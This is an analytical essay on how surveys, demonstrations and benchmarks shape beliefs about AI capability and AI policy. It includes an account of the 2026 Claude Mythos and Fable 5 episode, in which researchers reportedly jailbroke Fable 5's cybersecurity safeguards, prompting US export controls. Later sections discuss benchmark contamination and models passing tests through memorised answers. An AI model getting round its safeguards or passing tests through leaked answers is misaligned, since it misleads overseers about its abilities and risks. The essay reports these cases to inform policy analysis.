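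Each statement that Battiston and colleagues showed readers contained a promise as well as a prediction about AI. The pessimistic politician said that AI would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers from it. Readers could have come to support protecting workers without believing that AI would destroy jobs.

The effects did not seem to last. When the team surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any particular policy. But with roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it might have missed even an effect that had not shrunk.

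Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what people will do. About 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three online petitions about AI and automation, but around 3% signed. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced the share willing to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention most but had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

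### Why a null result can mean two things

An experiment on capability beliefs works in two steps, if it works at all. The message changes a belief, and the changed belief changes a preference. If each step is roughly linear, the total effect is a product:

effect on preference = shift in belief × effect of belief on preference

Suppose a vignette shifts people's beliefs by 0.1 standard deviations, and a change of one standard deviation in belief shifts their policy preference by 0.2 standard deviations. The vignette then shifts the preference by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 standard deviations, which is far too small for most experiments to detect.

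The smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect depends on how many people take part. With 610 people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(1/610 + 1/610), or about 0.057 standard deviations. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.16 standard deviations. Comparing Menon and Zhang's three vignette groups combined with the control group lowers this minimum only to about 0.13, and adjusting for respondents' characteristics can lower it a little more.

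The following table keeps the effect of belief on preference at 0.2 and varies how far the message moves the belief.

| Shift in belief (standard deviations) | Effect on preference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | about 39,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | about 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | about 610 |

A null result on policy therefore can't by itself show whether beliefs don't matter or the experiment failed to change them. Menon and Zhang's vignettes seem to have changed beliefs about timing very little, so their experiment would probably have found no effect on policy preferences even if those beliefs mattered a good deal. The experiment can still rule out a large effect of the vignettes themselves. If the difference between two of the groups were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.11. This suggests that campaigners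 are unlikely to transform public opinion by publicizing an alarming date.

Brodeur and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much a change in belief changes policy preferences. Their unfavourable text moved beliefs by 29.4 points and support for regulation by 5.4, while their favourable text moved them by 20.5 and 4.2. If the texts affected support only by changing those beliefs, each one-point change in belief changed support by about 0.2 points.

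The same experiment shows that this condition is hard to satisfy. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI. The ratio for these subsidies was 0.21 with the unfavourable text but 0.75 with the favourable one, which had specifically praised AI's use in making buildings more efficient. The favourable text probably advertised the subsidised product as well as changing people's opinion of AI's effect on the environment. The unfavourable text also lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on humanity in general by 10.5 points. A researcher who attributes the whole change in policy preferences to one belief will therefore tend to overstate that belief's influence.

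*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) applies the same two-step calculation to employers in the German tax advice industry. The researchers gave some employers information about how far machines could automate particular occupations, then multiplied the average shift in belief by the estimated effect of belief on the employers' plans. They found no evidence that the information changed whether the firms posted a vacancy in the following months.

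Other experiments come closer to measuring the two steps separately, but their results conflict. Haslberger and colleagues describe a series of studies that Zhang published in 2022, in which information about automation changed people's factual beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. But Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, report that workers' perceived chance of losing their job to automation has a causal effect on their policy preferences. Both results could be right if they concern different policies or different groups of workers.

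A small average effect can also result from opposite changes that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the US and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on the labour market. The information reduced their concern, but it changed their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

The imaginary legislators Ruth and Peter show why that can happen. Ruth puts the yearly chance of disaster at 2% and Peter puts it at 0.1%, while the expensive testing bill is worthwhile only if the chance is above 0.5%. Suppose a briefing convinces them both that the chance is 1%. Their average estimate hardly changes, but support for the bill doubles because Peter joins Ruth in voting yes. If the briefing had put the chance at 0.3%, Ruth would have switched to no and Peter would still have voted no. Changes in belief affect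 a vote on a particular policy mainly when they cross the point at which that policy becomes worthwhile, and a single average slope doesn't capture this.

### Harm, self-interest, trust and party

There is more evidence that perceived harm changes policy preferences than that perceived capability does. Perceived harm is the strongest predictor in the AIMS data, and experiments that varied what people read about AI's harms changed the policies they wanted, though only by a few points. Beliefs about capability may still cause some of the perceived harm. Someone who thinks AI can do her job has a reason to expect unemployment that a sceptic lacks. The experiments seldom measured the two beliefs separately, so researchers could mistake an effect of capability beliefs for an effect of perceived harm.

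The effect also depends on the kind of policy. According to Haslberger and colleagues, Gallego and others found in 2022 that information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating the people it hurts. The videos of AI doing workers' own tasks produced a similar split. Haslberger and colleagues' participants, by contrast, wanted more progressive social policy and fewer limits on AI.

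Battiston and colleagues found that all three of their statements, including the optimistic one, increased support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies by similar small amounts. Reading that AI will create jobs gives people no obvious new reason to want redistribution, so perhaps thinking about AI was enough to make them want government to act.

It is also unclear whether self-interest drives people's policy preferences. Workers' fears seem to follow the evidence somewhat. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of American workers, finds that people most often expect AI to replace them in occupations where early evidence suggests automation might occur. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) argue that both self-interest and concern for society shape attitudes to regulating AI. Bullock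 and colleagues report that information about AI replacing jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

Battiston and colleagues' statements changed people's policy views without significantly changing how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs. In the seven-country survey, occupation had no significant association with support for regulation. *What is Work For?* finds that people who work mainly for status worry a lot about their own jobs but less about AI's effect on society. So how much people fear for themselves can differ from how much they fear for society, and a message may affect only one of these fears.

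Bullock and colleagues found that trust in government predicted more support for slowing or banning AI, while trust in AI technology predicted less. Before any adjustment, though, their three-question index of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy. People who trust government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and those kinds of trust go with less support for restrictions. The positive link appears only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in the companies and the technology. Two of the three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the index partly measures confidence that regulation would work.

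In the seven-country survey, neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms was significantly associated with support for regulation. The survey asked whether AI requires regulation at all, and people who distrust the authorities may agree with that more easily than with a ban. None of these experiments randomly varied people's trust, so the evidence that trust affects policy preferences is still correlational.

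The evidence on partisanship is just as mixed. Left-right ideology made no significant difference to support for regulation across the seven countries. Among Americans in 2023, conservatives were somewhat more likely to support bans on advanced AI but no more likely to support slowing its development. In Germany, 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters wanted legal requirements for AI, though such high overall support limits how large the gap could be. Battiston and colleagues found that the effects of their statements did not differ significantly by political ideology.

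Their imaginary politician belonged to no party, however, and the main parties in all three countries said little about AI in 2024, so voters had few cues from their own side about what to think. The American local officials described earlier show that people in different parties can expect similar things of AI and still want different amounts of regulation. If party leaders make AI a partisan issue, many of their supporters could change their policy preferences without changing their beliefs about what AI can do.

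## Demonstrations and announcements, and the case of Claude Mythos

In most of those experiments, researchers with nothing to sell chose what people read or watched about AI. A company that demonstrates its own model also chooses what people see, but it usually wants to impress them. It can mislead them without saying anything false, because it chooses the task, decides which attempt to show and edits the recording.

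Suppose a model succeeds at some task one time in ten. If a presenter films 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^20 ≈ 0.88

so the presenter will probably have something good to show. A viewer thinks the model is equally likely to be a good one, which succeeds nine times in ten, or a poor one, which succeeds one time in ten. If the presenter makes only one attempt and it works, she should become 90% sure that the model is good. If she is watching the best of 20 attempts, she should be only 53% sure, because a poor model would nearly always have produced a success too. The two recordings could look exactly the same.

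The choice of task in a demonstration can mislead viewers even if the model succeeds every time. A person who can translate a poem can almost certainly follow a recipe, so people are used to inferring general ability from one impressive act. That inference is weaker for AI models because their abilities are more uneven than people's. A critic who posts a chatbot's silliest mistake exploits the same habit to make the model seem less capable overall.

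### A video that showed too much and a model that OpenAI held back

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In it, a person draws, moves cups and makes hand gestures while the model seems to watch and reply aloud immediately. Google's staff had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage. In one scene, the model appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures, but Google's post for developers shows that staff gave it pictures of all three gestures together and a hint that it was a game.

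Google disclosed under the video that it had reduced delays and shortened the answers, and it maintained that the prompts and outputs were real. But the editing led viewers to believe Gemini could follow live events and talk about them, which is much harder than answering questions about a few chosen pictures.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive material. Withholding a model for that reason implies that it is capable enough to cause harm, and also makes that claim harder for outsiders to check. Unlike most demonstrations, OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, came with a label saying how many tries it took, which was ten.

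OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may have been small from the start, or the delay may have helped people prepare for it. Either would explain the lack of strong evidence, so the outcome doesn't show whether the original warning was justified.

People also use demonstrations to warn legislators. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI with a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by software that imitated his voice. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the recording changed any senator's mind. The experiment in which workers watched AI do their own tasks gives better evidence of a demonstration's effect, but its subjects were not legislators.

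A demonstration helped prompt a government order in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Officials already had reason to think the underlying model was dangerous, because Anthropic had been telling them so since April.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Investors reacted to Claude Mythos before Anthropic had announced it. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a model that it said posed security risks, and the news lowered cybersecurity companies' share prices, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

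Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All of them were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers acquired similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

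Anthropic claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that developers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

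For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the company had them in April. This stops a company from inventing discoveries later. But a hash doesn't show how many searches failed, what each success cost or how much the staff helped, although Anthropic stated that the model had found nearly all the flaws without human steering. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that the conditions behind the discoveries were unclear.

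Outsiders had more evidence than they had with GPT-2, because about 50 organisations could try the model on their own code. Some of them, such as Google, compete with Anthropic and had no obvious reason to praise its model. Others sell security products and may gain if customers fear AI attacks. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, and that it was adding about 150 organisations.

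Observers who had seen much the same evidence reached different conclusions. The software developer Simon Willison judged the restriction necessary on the day of the announcement (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about Mythos, later gave 50/50 odds that people had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). The think tank IAPS based a policy recommendation directly on the capability claims, urging policymakers in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat the model as a national security risk that required urgent action.

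### What independent testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview exercises in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

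Three of the ten attempts succeeded. A film of one success would have been accurate but would have hidden the seven failures. The success rate is also uncertain, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A low rate is less comforting here than it would be for a model that books flights, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

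The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network, and that the tests couldn't show whether it could defeat good defences. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on computation, so the test may have understated what it could do with more computation.

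METR measured something broader. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model would complete half the time. METR times experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simple form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time an expert takes, h is the model's time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of 16 hours doesn't necessarily work alone for 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do, and that METR's timings reflect a newcomer to the project rather than someone who knows the code.

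METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours (about one to seven working days). The estimate is uncertain mainly because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take an expert 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and in January it had already warned against treating its time horizons as precise (METR, 2026). The estimate supports Anthropic's general claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but it can't show how far ahead the model was, and it provides little evidence about hacking in particular.

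The most useful review was *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 11 June 2026. It separates the ability to find a flaw from the ability to exploit one, which Anthropic had combined in its claim. Epoch AI merged about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

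Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to the existence of two versions of Mythos Preview. The sceptics relied on scores from testers who had used an early version, which did perform much like GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one in April. Several of the tests were also so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the best models.

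The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded, and found that the number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners large credits to look for flaws. The number of discoveries is roughly

flaws found = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar

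A rise of 262% means 3.62 times as many flaws. Organisations could get that result by spending 3.62 times as much on a model no better than the last one. To separate the effect of spending from that of a better model, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same budget and the same code.

Partners' accounts don't settle the matter either. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than the earlier tools had. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, although recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole codebase for it.

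Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but an uncertain one in finding them. Its main advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves reviewers time. Anthropic was therefore right about a leap in exploiting flaws, but the thousands of discoveries that made its announcement so striking were weaker evidence of a leap in finding them.

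### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests for help with potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Anthropic warned that without the safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

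An executive order of 2 June had just directed agencies to set up voluntary tests of such models before release, and explicitly avoided a licensing regime. Several people told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Chow describes the measure as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

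The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals and didn't explain which of those uses the models would serve. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's questions counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model. Rep. Liccardo's office, in its 18 June letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the action an apparently significant new use of export powers. A legal technology company sued five days later.

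Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic and from officials' comments to reporters. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or bypass its safeguards. The administration then asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Tech Policy Press reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. S&P Global reports that a Commerce official declined to confirm or deny Jassy's reported role when a member of Congress later asked about it. Amazon has mixed interests because it sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops its own.

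Anthropic agrees that a report from Amazon prompted the order, but says that the bypass affected Fable 5 and exposed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable 5 when given the same problems. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

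A demonstration of danger needs this kind of comparison, because an audience that sees a powerful model do something alarming may attribute it to the model's special power when a cheaper model could have done the same. Still, Anthropic ran the comparison in its own defence, and it shows only that these particular results were ordinary. A more determined user of the same technique might still have got something worse.

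Officials gave a much more serious account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. This contradicts Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, some of the department's specialists rated the safeguards more highly than the officials behind the order did.

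### Did the capability claims cause the order?

The timing of the government's response counts against the simple explanation that Anthropic advertised a dangerous model and the government believed it. Anthropic made its most dramatic claims in April, and for two months the government held discussions with the company but imposed no export controls. It acted only after Anthropic had released a version of the model to the public and Amazon had reported a bypass.

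Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said that in their first call, officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. On either account, the dispute over how to respond probably made a formal order more likely.

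Relations were already poor. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as too dangerous for government use. An official who distrusted the company for that reason might have read the Amazon report less charitably or been quicker to use a blunt legal tool. No published evidence shows that the dispute caused the order, and Anthropic publicly called the order a misunderstanding rather than retaliation.

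But these other explanations don't make the capability claims irrelevant. The risk from a model with safeguards is roughly

chance that the safeguards fail × harm the model could do without them

Amazon's report raised officials' estimate of the first factor. Their estimate of the second rested at least partly on what Anthropic and independent testers had reported about Mythos since April. According to Anthropic, other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and the government restricted none of them. If Anthropic's account of the report is right, the officials were reacting less to what Fable 5 had done than to what they believed it could do. If the officials' account is right, they had direct evidence of the model's full abilities and needed Anthropic's earlier claims much less.

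The order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. This suggests that a bypass of Fable 5 was not the only concern. The official who spoke to Axios also said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That reason makes sense only to someone who thinks the model is a serious threat.

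The terms on which Commerce eased its controls are consistent with mixed motives. On 26 June it let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government research.

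Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That could have settled a dispute about one bypass, but the broader commitments also gave the government more information about future models and more time to examine them. This would be valuable to officials who expected those models to be even stronger. None of the terms required Anthropic to make its models less capable. Although the executive order had avoided requiring approval, Lutnick described the government's work as an effort to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a statement quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

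OpenAI's next model provides a partial test of these explanations. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that models this capable were now treated this way. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, and the request did not follow a reported bypass (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)).

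| Model | Intended users | What officials reportedly reacted to | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners | Anthropic's claims and briefings | Discussions, no export controls |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public and trusted partners respectively | A reported bypass and Anthropic's response | Export controls, after release |
| GPT-5.6 | The public | "Mythos-like" capability | A request to limit access, before release |

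The GPT-5.6 case suggests that once a company planned a public release, the belief that its model was highly capable was enough to lead to some restriction. The bypass and the bad relations may explain why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI received a request. However, the two cases are not independent, because officials dealt with GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the Fable 5 order and might have left it alone without that dispute.

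### What other developers could learn

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. The model is back, but the new filter interrupts harmless coding work more often, which continues to hurt the company. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

The consequences were milder for OpenAI. It began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and released the model broadly 13 days later, on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that agreeing to the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, The Information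 reports. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and developers.

Other developers could conclude that they should show officials a powerful model early and cooperate. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its delay was shorter and milder than Anthropic's. They could also conclude that a developer does better when officials don't compare its model with Mythos. "Mythos-like" had become an informal threshold with no published definition, so a company couldn't be sure in advance which test results would put its model over that threshold.

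There is no sign in this episode that OpenAI played down its results. It briefed officials on what GPT-5.6 could do and presented the largest version, Sol, as its most powerful model. A developer that did play down its results would be harder to notice, because outsiders would see only an unremarkable release.

Being seen as highly capable also brought Anthropic benefits. Project Glasswing put its model into use at many of the world's largest technology companies and gave the company a part in drafting industry standards. Within weeks of the April announcement, OpenAI announced a restricted cybersecurity model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber (Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026)). OpenAI may have been acting out of caution, imitating a successful launch, or both, but it evidently didn't think advertising such a model would do it more harm than good.

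Anthropic's emphasis changed with its circumstances. In April it stressed how far Mythos Preview exceeded earlier models. In June, with Fable 5 offline, it stressed that weaker models could match everything in the Amazon report and that Fable 5 offered attackers no unique abilities. The statements are consistent, because the first concerned the underlying model and the second a product with safeguards. But an official who heard only the April message would have formed a very different belief about AI capability from one who heard only the June message, and Anthropic had an interest in sending each message when it did.

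## How benchmark scores overstate or understate capability

A benchmark should be harder to manipulate than a demonstration, because it fixes the tasks and the scoring rule in advance. But other choices can still make a model seem more or less capable than it is. A developer decides what goes into the training data, a tester decides how many attempts the model gets, a company decides which scores to publish, and a journalist decides how to describe them.

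SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, both overstated and understated capability. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after engineers checked each of its 500 problems, which come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code to repair it. The changed code must then pass tests the model can't see.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

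In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common fault was that hidden tests required a detail missing from the problem description. One test required a function with a particular name, so a model that fixed the code correctly but chose another name would fail.

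The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Much of the apparent slowdown in AI progress may therefore have come from this limit of the test.

Some models nonetheless passed tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, its written reasoning included details from the project's release notes, among them a parameter that the tests required. It may have guessed some of the other answers. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months.

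This problem, called contamination, occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the benchmark's official repairs or problem descriptions from memory. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If the estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have earned at least 10 of those points on broken tasks. One reason is that some tests were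 too lenient; engineers judged that incomplete repairs could pass on 9.4% of the tasks.

The first audit was likely to miss lenient tests because it examined only problems that a model had often failed. OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, since it competes on them. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also labels the older benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

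### How many attempts count

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any task in a benchmark each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. If the tester allows one attempt, the model's expected score is 20%. If the tester allows ten and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

or 89%. If a safety framework imposed extra precautions on models that scored above 50%, this model would escape them with three attempts per task and face them with four.

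A second model might always solve the same fifth of the tasks and never solve the rest. It would also score 20% on one attempt, but more attempts wouldn't raise its score.

| Attempts allowed | Model with a 20% chance on every task | Model that always solves the same 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% |

Real models fall somewhere between these two. If a developer publishes only the single-attempt score, readers can't tell where its model falls. Which score matters more depends on how the model will be used. The ten-attempt score is more relevant to a rule about hacking, since a hacker can keep trying. A company that lets a model pay its invoices needs the first attempt to be right.

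A model's benchmark score can depend as much on its tools as on how many attempts it gets. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

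Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no test can show that a model lacks an ability. That may be too strict for some policy purposes. A regulator worried about amateur criminals needs to know only what amateurs could get a model to do, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess this kind of misuse if they were better than the likely attackers at bringing out the model's abilities, but think current tests fall short of that.

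Testers often lack the time to test more thoroughly. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often shared a single connection with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests. A developer may also have motives for weak testing, but these limits would lower scores even if everyone wanted an accurate result.

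Changing the test conditions between models can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. According to the software vendor MindStudio, Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's launch chart ran under less favourable conditions. The adapter may well reflect how people use the product, but it could also account for some of the gap between the models, and the chart alone can't show how much.

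### Which scores people publish

A company can also raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, whose scores differ only by luck and follow a normal distribution. The highest of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the published version will seem about 15 points better than it is.

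In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. They found that a few large companies could test many private versions there and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about 2 standard deviations above the average.

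The site's operators replied that any developer could test versions before release, and that new votes would correct a score that was high by luck. The second point is a good answer if the versions are equally good. If they differ, new votes will confirm that visitors like the chosen version best, but they may like it for a friendly manner that has little to do with the abilities a regulator cares about.

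A company can also make its model look better by choosing which benchmark to cite. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as state of the art in software engineering, among other fields. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on one test, Terminal Bench 4.0, by 57.9% to 55.8%. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on an Epoch AI index that combines many programming benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic could each cite an accurate figure as evidence that its own model was better at programming.

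Failures are even easier to leave out when there is no fixed list of tasks. AI has recently solved several open problems in mathematics, but Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that nobody has disclosed how many problems the models attempted. They also cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the cost of these results and the amount of human help are often unclear. The successes show that AI can do such work, but we can't tell from them how often it succeeds.

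### When the best models reach the top

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became nearly useless for comparing the best models within 14 months of its launch. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

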